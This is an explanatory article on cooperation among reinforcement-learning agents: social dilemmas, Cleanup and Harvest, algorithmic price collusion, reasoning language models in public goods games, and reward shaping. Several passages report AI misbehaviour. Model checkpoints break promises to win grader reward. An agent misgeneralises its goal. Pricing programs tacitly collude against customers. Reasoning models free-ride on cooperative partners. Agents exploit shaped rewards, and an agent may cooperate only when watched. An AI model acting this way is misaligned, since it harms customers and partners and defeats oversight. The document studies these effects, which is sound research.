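# Cooperation among learning agents whose training reward shapes their behaviour

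## Learning agents, rewards and social dilemmas

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, its reward, after each action in its environment, and shifts over time towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Examples of such settings are self-driving cars at a junction and trading programs in one market. Some groups of learning agents end up cooperating, while others ruin a resource that all their members need. Much of the difference comes from the reward, which is one of the few things a designer can change directly.

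### Several learners at once

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. It may be a small table or a large neural network, and learning changes it. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less, weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 but almost none at γ = 0.9, so an agent with the lower setting has little reason to avoid a loss that far off.

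The usual model for several agents is the Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and the agents' joint action, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. At every step, the agents act simultaneously and each receives its own reward. In most work on mixed motives, each agent sees only part of the state.

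If all the agents share one reward function, their interests coincide, and the difficulty is coordinating and working out whose action earned the reward. If their rewards always sum to zero, an agent can gain only when others lose. Most situations of interest fall between these extremes. They include social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

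The simplest way to train a group of agents is to have each one learn independently. An independent learner maximises its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment, so any single-agent algorithm can train it. But this environment keeps changing. Whenever one agent improves its policy, the same actions by the others have different results, so the standard proofs that learning settles on a best policy no longer apply.

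The standard account of where such learners might settle is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The test for one takes each agent in turn, holds the other agents' policies fixed, and checks whether the agent's best reply earns more than its current policy. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. A game can have several equilibria, some better for every agent than others, or a single equilibrium that is worse for every agent than an outcome they could reach by changing their policies together.

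### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma is a game of that last kind. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, a player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore better whatever the partner does. The same is true for the partner, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma requires only that T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment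 for mutual defection and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. Some definitions also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

Trust does not remove the incentive to defect. A player who is certain that its partner will cooperate gains 2 points by defecting, more than the 1 point it would gain against a defector. This is a conflict of interest because defecting raises a player's own payoff but lowers the pair's total, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does.

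Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the same two players meet repeatedly with no known last round. Suppose one player cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. Steady cooperation with this player returns 3/(1 − γ), while defecting returns 5 at once and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when γ is at least one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash pointed out in comments on the first experiment with the game that this strategy is an equilibrium when the game is repeated indefinitely. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs alone do not determine which of the two a pair of learners will reach.

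The stag hunt looks similar and works differently. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best to do the same, since this yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. But hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average, which exceeds 3 only when p is above three quarters. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, describes the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit, and the question it raises as one of trust.

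Whoever sets the rewards has a different task in each game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium only if someone changes the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 points for defecting is enough to make cooperation the better choice against any partner. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but the learners lack a way to reach it, because an agent that hunts stag while its partner is still choosing at random will average 2 points and learn to prefer hare.

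In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) call the two motives to defect greed and fear. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator yields a higher reward than mutual cooperation, and fear is present when mutual defection yields a higher reward than being exploited. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, while the stag hunt has only fear. Their formal definition of a social dilemma requires at least one of the two, so it includes the stag hunt. A stricter definition, requiring that each agent gain by defecting, would exclude it.

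### Cleanup and Harvest

In a matrix game, cooperation is a single move that an agent can select, but in a fishery or an irrigation system it is a long series of ordinary actions that a learner has to discover, and whose benefits come late and go mostly to others. Researchers study this with sequential social dilemmas, Markov games in which whole policies, rather than single moves, count as cooperative or defecting. Two of these games, Cleanup and Harvest, have become standard. In the versions that Hughes and colleagues used, five agents move about a two-dimensional grid, each sees a window of 15 by 15 cells around itself, and an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats.

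In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard that gets its water from a river some distance away. On each step, more waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and beyond a threshold they stop growing. Every episode starts just past that threshold, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Agents remove waste with a cleaning beam, but they earn no reward for cleaning and can't pick apples while they are at the river. Each agent does best by staying in the orchard while others clean, but if they all stay there, none of them gets any reward.

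In Harvest, an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 when three or more apples lie within two cells, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An empty spot therefore refills in about 20 steps on average in a dense patch, but takes about 200 steps of a 1,000-step episode beside a single remaining apple. A stripped patch stays empty until the next episode. Picking quickly earns each agent more reward at first but leaves the group with fewer apples later. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes Cleanup as asymmetric provision, in which cleaners make a sacrifice and everyone benefits, and Harvest as symmetric restraint, in which every agent faces the same temptation.

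In both games, agents can also sanction one another, which means rewarding or punishing each other for their behaviour. A fining beam takes 1 point from its user and 50 from its target.

It is not obvious from rules like these that a game is a social dilemma, so Hughes and colleagues tested whether Harvest and Cleanup are. In Harvest, they forced some agents to cooperate by blocking them from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they forced some agents to free-ride by removing their cleaning beam, and gave the rest a small group reward so that they would clean. They compared what a cooperator and a defector earned for each number of other cooperators. The payoffs in both games met the definition of a social dilemma.

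The two names now cover a family of variants, so a score on one version is a poor guide to the score on another. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) notes that Cleanup is part of Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of multi-agent test environments. In the version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an agent loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam, which makes free-riding even more attractive. In one experiment in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the cleaning beam fails half the time. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) keeps both dilemmas but generates new layouts and hides some of the rules, so agents have to infer those rules as they play.

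### Environment reward, training reward and the agent's aims

Environment reward is the payoff the task itself gives an agent. The figures in the two tables and the apples are environment rewards. Training reward is the whole signal the learning algorithm maximises, which is the environment reward plus any added terms. The two are often the same, but they can differ when a designer uses reward shaping, which means adding terms to the environment reward to guide learning. Suppose the designer of a prisoner's dilemma subtracts 3 points from the training reward of any player that defects. A lone defector then trains on 2 instead of 5, two defectors train on −2 each, and cooperation becomes the better choice against any partner. The game itself has not changed, and a player that defects against a cooperator still receives 5 points of environment reward. Some added terms do not have this effect.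 Potential-based shaping, for example, leaves the equilibria unchanged.

Reward can also come from judgements of behaviour. Peer approval is reward or punishment that other agents in the same environment choose to give. Learned approval is reward from a model trained to predict what some judge or group would approve of.

None of this yet describes what the trained agent wants, if it wants anything. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a policy can be one number, the probability of cooperating. Training with the 3-point charge pushes that number towards 1. The trained program then contains a number close to 1, but no record of the charge, the 5 points or the other player. If the designer removes the charge, the program goes on cooperating, at least until further training changes the number.

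Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues the same for much larger systems. In the common policy-gradient methods, reward changes the network so that some actions become more likely in some situations. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin learns routines for spotting rubbish and carrying it. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent had such thoughts and they led to the rewarded action. Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue it, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanied the reward, and evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that aim at fitness as such.

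*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent avoids enemies on its way to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When it was moved elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies skilfully. Training had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the agent had learned to go to the end of the level. This error became rarer the more often the coin's position varied during training.

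Turner's essay leaves open the harder case of language models, which have already been trained on text about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other described one that rewards honesty. The models were then given a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after the second. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Some trained models therefore do act on their beliefs about what earns reward, and in this run more training strengthened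 that tendency. This rules out the view that reward never becomes a target, but the test cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

The safest reading is that training reward selects behaviour but leaves open what produces it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this argument for AI systems in general. An agent that seeks reward, one that seeks reward only to gain influence later, and one with a collection of narrow habits can all earn the highest reward in the same training. Similarly, an agent that learned to cooperate by cleaning the river under threat of fines may clean whenever it sees waste, or only when an agent that might fine it is close by. If such an agent was always close by in training, the two policies earned the same reward, and their behaviour would differ only when no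 such agent was nearby.

### Scoring cooperation

Cooperation is usually measured by the collective return, the sum of all agents' returns in environment reward. Shaped reward is unsuitable because its scale depends on how the designer shapes it. For example, adding 10 points to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma gives two defectors a total of 22 points of training reward, compared with the 6 that two cooperators earn in the original game, even though the defectors behave no better than before. Methods that add different terms to the reward can therefore be compared only on environment reward.

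Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix the things people want for their own sake with things they want as means. Shaping does this on purpose. For example, a designer who gives agents 1 point for each piece of waste they clear in Cleanup is rewarding a means. Five agents who clean all day and never collect an apple would score well on this shaped reward, but their collective return would be zero.

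The fines in Cleanup and Harvest are part of the game's rewards, so each hit lowers the collective return by 51 points, as much as leaving 51 apples uneaten. In one set of Harvest experiments by Hughes and colleagues, agents that punished over-pickers kept the apples growing, but the group lost a large part of the gain to fines. The same agents therefore look better when judged by apples eaten than by collective return.

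A sum also doesn't show how rewards are divided. A defector and a cooperator together earn 5 points, nearly as many as two cooperators, but the defector gets all 5. Hughes and colleagues therefore also report equality, based on the differences between agents' returns, and sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards. Even a good sustainability score should be checked against how the agents behaved. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on a version of Harvest in which a beam temporarily removes its target from play. In that work, agents learned to remove one another, and the apples lasted because fewer agents were left to pick them.

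## What learners do when each is rewarded only for its own results

The baseline for judging any change to the reward is a group of independent learners, each trained only on its own environment reward. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, these learners end up defecting. When the game is repeated, they sometimes cooperate, and the payoffs alone don't determine whether they do.

### A single round

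Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating earns 3q on average, since a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The gain from cooperating instead of defecting is therefore

3q − (1 + 4q) = −(1 + q).

If an agent cooperates with probability p and its partner cooperates with probability q, the agent's expected reward is 3pq + (1 − p)(1 + 4q). The slope of this expression in p is −(1 + q), which is negative for every q. A policy-gradient learner follows that slope, so although single updates are noisy, they lower p on average until the agent defects every time. The average push toward defection is stronger when the partner cooperates more often.

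Two learners that both start at p = 0.5 earn an average of 2.25 points each, but only 1 point each once both always defect. Each learner's decline comes from its partner's change of policy, so neither learner's update corrects for it. When an agent switches from defecting to cooperating, it loses 1 + q points and its partner gains 4 − q, so the pair gains 3 − 2q, which is at least 1 point. The agent's training reward includes its own loss but not its partner's gain.

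### Why learners miss cooperation in the repeated game

Repetition gives an agent a selfish reason to cooperate if its partner punishes defection. Grim trigger, the strategy described earlier, responds to a first defection by defecting forever. A defector then gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round, so grim trigger sustains cooperation when γ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 with the payoffs used here. At γ = 0.9, the discounted losses come to 18 points, nine times the gain.

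Learners often fail to reach this equilibrium even when they are patient enough. An agent can punish defection only if its policy takes the partner's past moves as input. If the partner's policy ignores the agent's past moves, the agent's choice has no effect on later rounds, and cooperating lowers its reward by 1 + q each time, however patient it is. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) placed agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent remembered only its own last move. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest value. When they trained on game payoffs alone, cooperation stayed low, even though exploiting a cooperator yielded only 5% more than cooperating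 with it.

Memory makes punishment possible, but the agents still have to learn to use it. At the start of training they act more or less at random, so neither punishes the other for defecting. Each agent therefore learns that defecting earns more reward, and both may settle on defection before either has learned to retaliate. After that, an agent that tries cooperating alone loses 1 point each time. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor, so giving more weight to future rewards does not help the agents move away from it.

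The difficulty resembles the stag hunt. Suppose each agent could choose between grim trigger and permanent defection. For a patient agent with γ = 0.9, grim trigger is the better choice if the partner has more than a 1 in 17 chance of using it too. At γ = 0.6, the chance has to be above one half. But learners change one response at a time rather than choosing between finished strategies. They also explore, meaning they sometimes try an action other than the one that currently looks best. If each player strays from its policy in 1% of rounds, the first accidental defection comes after about 50 rounds on average, and grim trigger responds by defecting in every later round.

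Learners can go wrong in more ways in games with more players and more actions. Du and colleagues point out in their review that mixed-motive games contain many sub-optimal equilibria, and each agent searches among them while the others' learning changes its environment.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

The first experiments with deep reinforcement learning in sequential social dilemmas came before Cleanup and Harvest. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two games played by independent learners with small neural networks in place of Q-learning's table.

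In the game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple reappears some time after a player takes it. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a fixed number of steps. Hitting the other player earns no reward, so its only benefit is having the apples to oneself for a while. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples came back and how long a hit player stayed out, trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting, and measured how often they fired.

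Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less so where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in how often agents fired were almost always increases. When apples reappear faster than one player can collect them, an agent rewarded only for its own results gains nothing by removing the other player. The peaceful agents therefore had no reason to fire, and had not learned restraint.

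In the game Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was higher or the distance was greater. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

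To find out which dilemma the agents faced, Leibo and colleagues treated policies trained in the most peaceful settings as cooperators and those trained in the most aggressive settings as defectors. They paired the policies and entered the average returns in a two-by-two table. Most of the Gathering settings that formed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. In chicken, an agent has a motive to exploit a cooperator but would rather be exploited than have both defect.

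A payoff table was a poor guide to what the agents would learn. Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks being better at the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone.

In both games, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more readily, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma patience supports cooperation. In Gathering this is probably because firing takes time now and benefits the agent only later, when the rival is gone. A high discount factor supports cooperation only if defecting brings a later loss, such as punishment or a ruined resource. If defecting means giving something up now for a later gain, a patient agent has more reason to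 defect.

### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Firms that compete on price face a similar dilemma. They all do well if they all charge high prices, but each can earn more by undercutting the others, and if they all undercut, their profits fall. Cooperation here means keeping prices high.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices in simulated markets. In the main version, two identical firms set prices simultaneously in each period and could base them on recent prices. Each program learned from its own firm's profit. After every choice, it replaced the table entry for that action with a weighted average of the old value and the profit just received plus the discount factor γ times the highest value in the next situation. The programs could not communicate, had no prior information about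 the market and were not instructed to collude. For each set of conditions, the researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each until behaviour settled.

The programs typically settled on prices a little below what a monopolist would charge and well above the equilibrium price for a single round. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew, but remained substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the firms differed and when the market was partly random.

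High prices alone would not prove that the programs had learned to cooperate. In a 2008 experiment that Calvano and colleagues discuss, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output, which raises prices. But the effect was larger for programs with no memory and no concern for the future, which could not punish a rival. Those programs had probably failed to find the most profitable policy. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the strategies as well as the prices. When one firm undercut, the programs punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to the earlier prices. Such a policy can survive exploration better than grim trigger, because an accidental price cut does not end cooperation permanently.

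The result is strong evidence against the view that self-interested learners always end in mutual defection. However, the learners needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to finish learning, though prices began to rise much earlier.

### Conditions for escaping mutual defection

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two Q-learners can start from permanent defection and learn to cooperate. Each player remembers only the previous round, which has four possible outcomes: both cooperated, both defected, only the first player defected, or only the second did. Both players choose their actions from the same table of Q-values, an arrangement called self-play.

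The policy they reach is called Pavlov. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. After a lone defection, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. The punishment lasts one round, so a defector gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round. Pavlov is stable only if γ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this ratio is 1, so Pavlov is not stable for any γ below 1, although grim trigger is stable from γ = 0.5.

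The experiments used a milder dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 3.6, defecting alone 3.8, mutual defection 2 and cooperating alone 1.8. The threshold for Pavlov is then only 0.125, and the players had a discount factor of 0.6. If they never explore, they reach cooperation in the following steps:

1. Both players defect. The only entry that changes is the value of defecting after mutual defection, which sinks towards 5, the discounted value of earning 2 points forever.
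2. If the entry for cooperating in that situation started above 5, it eventually becomes the larger of the two. Both players read the same table, so they switch in the same round and neither exploits the other.
3. The players still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. This lowers the value of defecting after mutual cooperation towards 6.5.
4. If the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation started above 6.5, it becomes the larger one, and the players cooperate from then on.

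The proof requires starting values high enough that the players come to rate cooperation, which they have not yet tried, above defection once defection has earned less than they expected. These optimistic starting values also have upper limits. Here, the entry in step 2 must start below 6.5 and the entry in step 4 below 9, which is the value of earning 3.6 forever.

When the players do explore, they still learn to cooperate with high probability if exploration is rare and each update changes the table only a little. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of exploration rate and step size. At an exploration rate of 20%, the players never learned to cooperate. A neural network also learned the Pavlov strategy by playing against itself, even though it began by defecting because it had first trained against a random opponent.

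The shared table removes much of the difficulty, because two separate learners might switch at different times, and whichever cooperated first would be exploited. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on the shared table. They cite earlier simulations in which separate learners moved between several strategies but still played Pavlov most of the time. According to the earlier theory they review, Q-learners without memory have no equilibrium in which cooperating has the higher value, though some settle into partial cooperation.

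The discount threshold determines whether a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the starting values, the amount of exploration and the size of the updates affect whether learners find it. A designer can change all three without changing the reward.

### The cost to customers

The collective return counts only the agents' rewards, so two pricing programs that keep prices high would score well on it. Their customers pay more, but they are not agents in the game and their losses are not part of any agent's reward. Bertrand and colleagues note that economists treat this outcome as harmful and that collusion between sellers is illegal, while researchers in reinforcement learning usually treat cooperation as desirable.

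They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017. Adopting it raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. This is consistent with collusion between the programs, but their strategies can't be inferred from margins alone. The law may have difficulty with such cases because, as Calvano and colleagues observe, competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, and their programs made none.

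Whether cooperation among learners is good therefore depends on how it affects people whose interests the training reward leaves out. Rewarding the programs for each other's profits as well as their own would make customers even worse off.

### Language models trained to reason

Unlike the learners described so far, a language model starts a game with habits from earlier training. It often cooperates in a single round, where a learner trained on the payoffs would not. Language models trained against each other can turn to defection. Two studies from 2025 instead used finished models, whose weights stayed fixed during play, and tested whether they cooperate less if their developers trained them to reason, meaning to work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

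In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a shared pot, which is doubled and divided equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, so each player always earns more by keeping them. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials. When they made it write out 15 reasoning steps first, the figure fell to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

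They then compared pairs of models from four companies, with and without reasoning. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

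The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but how much less varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected even without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always cooperated even with reasoning.

In another experiment, groups of four agents played a public goods game for ten rounds, without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. Over time, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more, but in groups with two of each, cooperation ended below 50%.

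Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members, so if all seven agents were in one group, a contributor got back about 0.23 of each token. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

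The four models without reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of them ever gave 5 or less. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and gave 5 or less in 69% of cases, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 on average and gave 5 or less in 51%. People who had played a similar game in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3 tokens. They punished more than they rewarded, while every language model did the opposite.

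One comparison in this study complicates its conclusion, because more reasoning did not steadily reduce cooperation. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 and then 12.6 tokens, while the share of contributions of 5 tokens or less went from 7% to zero and then to 30%. The results for the highest setting and for o1-preview are not secure, because each had only one run, while the other models had five.

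The two studies' results also differ for DeepSeek-V3. The model contributed 14.3 of 20 tokens in the game with sanctions, but it cooperated in only 23 of 100 trials in the public goods game used by Li and Shirado. The games differed in repetition, the chance to reward others and the wording of the instructions. A model's score in one game is therefore weak evidence of a general tendency to cooperate.

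The studies show that several reasoning models available by early 2025 cooperated much less than models without reasoning training, but not that reasoning was the cause. Two models from one company can differ in their data, their size and every later stage of training. Li and Shirado only assume that paired models share the same foundations, and the models in the other study are not matched pairs. The test on GPT-4o avoids this problem by using the same model throughout, but it changes the instructions. In one trial, the steps GPT-4o produced for itself included ensuring its self-interest, which may push the answer towards defection regardless of how long the reasoning is. Newer models may behave differently because training methods have changed a good deal since early 2025.

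There is even less evidence about the effect of the reward. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback made the models generous by default, and that reasoning methods carried over a competitive approach from programs built to win at poker. Neither study varied the training reward, so both suggestions remain guesses. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different rewards, keep everything else the same, and have them all play the same games.

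## Reward changes that leave the equilibria where they were

Starting values and exploration can decide whether learners reach cooperation, although neither is part of the game. Some changes to the reward also guide learning without adding or removing any Nash equilibria. Potential-based shaping adds a term to each agent's reward, while the difference reward replaces a reward that a whole team shares. Both can help agents find cooperation that is already stable, but neither can make it stable.

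### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding an agent for progress towards a goal can teach it never to get there. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth forever, at 1 point per round trip, earns more than reaching the goal. This happened in practice in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

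The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent goes back. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's own discount factor. If there is no discounting and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses an extra 3 points, so the round trip earns −2, as it did before the designer changed the reward.

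The same cancellation happens on every path. Over three steps, the discounted shaping terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the last state has a potential of zero, the shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices do not affect where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

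Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for a single agent. They also proved the converse, that any added term that is not potential-based makes a worse policy look best in some environments. Such a term can still be harmless in a particular game. Subtracting half a point for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is not potential-based, yet mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But a designer who doesn't know how the environment works can safely add only potential-based terms.

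Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria when there are several agents. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy. With the other agents' policies fixed, shaping lowers the return of each policy an agent could choose by the same Φ(s₀), so it does not change which policy switches raise its return. This holds whether the designer shapes one agent's reward or everyone's. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the converse for several agents as well, and let each agent have its own potential function.

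Shaping can change which behaviour is optimal if the last state of an episode has a nonzero potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can end an episode in one of two states. The first has a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops prevents this, and that includes states where it stops only because time has run out. In Harvest, for example, the state at the last step must be given zero potential, though the same state can keep its usual potential earlier in the episode.

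The potentials can change during training. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the guarantee still holds if each state's potential is the one it had when the agent arrived there, because the sum then cancels as before. One of their tests drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every step, and a single agent in a maze still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, though more slowly. Designers can therefore use potentials that a program estimates during training, without waiting for the estimates to settle.

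### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt under shaping

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has one state in which the players choose, and then it ends. The final potential is zero, so shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to a player's reward whether it cooperates or defects. With Φ(s₀) = 2, the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 3, 1, −1 and −2. Against a partner that cooperates with probability q, cooperating still earns 1 + q points less than defecting, whatever the potential. A designer could put a high potential on the outcome in which both players cooperated, but that would break the condition that final states have zero potential. It would be an ordinary bonus for cooperating and, like the 3-point penalty for defecting discussed earlier, would work by changing the game.

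In the repeated game, mutual cooperation can already be an equilibrium. Shaping can influence whether learners reach it without lowering the discount factor at which grim trigger becomes stable. This is possible because, as Devlin and Kudenko (2011) explain, shaping a Q-learner with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to all its starting values for state s. Given the same experience, a shaped learner and an unshaped learner with those starting values make the same choices, provided they choose by comparing the values of actions within a state.

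The two Q-learners of Bertrand and colleagues learned to cooperate only if their table entries for cooperating started between 5 and 6.5 after mutual defection and between 6.5 and 9 after mutual cooperation. If the table instead started at zero, with a slight edge for defecting, the players would go on defecting without shaping. Potentials of 6 for the state after mutual defection and 8 for the state after mutual cooperation have the same effect as starting values in the required ranges, so with them the players would learn to cooperate. The shaping determines which of the existing equilibria these learners reach, without creating a new one.

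Devlin and Kudenko tested this kind of selection in a game that resembles the stag hunt. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents choose a or b at the same time, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky route and matching. The risky route beats the safe one only if the agents match more than 95% of the time, and agents that still choose at random match half the time.

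Each experiment had 100 runs, in which pairs of independent Q-learners played 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the pairs reached the best equilibrium in 72% of runs. When the potentials rose along the path to the matched outcome, they reached it in every run. When the failed match had the highest potential, they never reached the best equilibrium and settled on the safe route instead. Even this misleading potential did not make them settle on the failed match, because it is not an equilibrium of the game.

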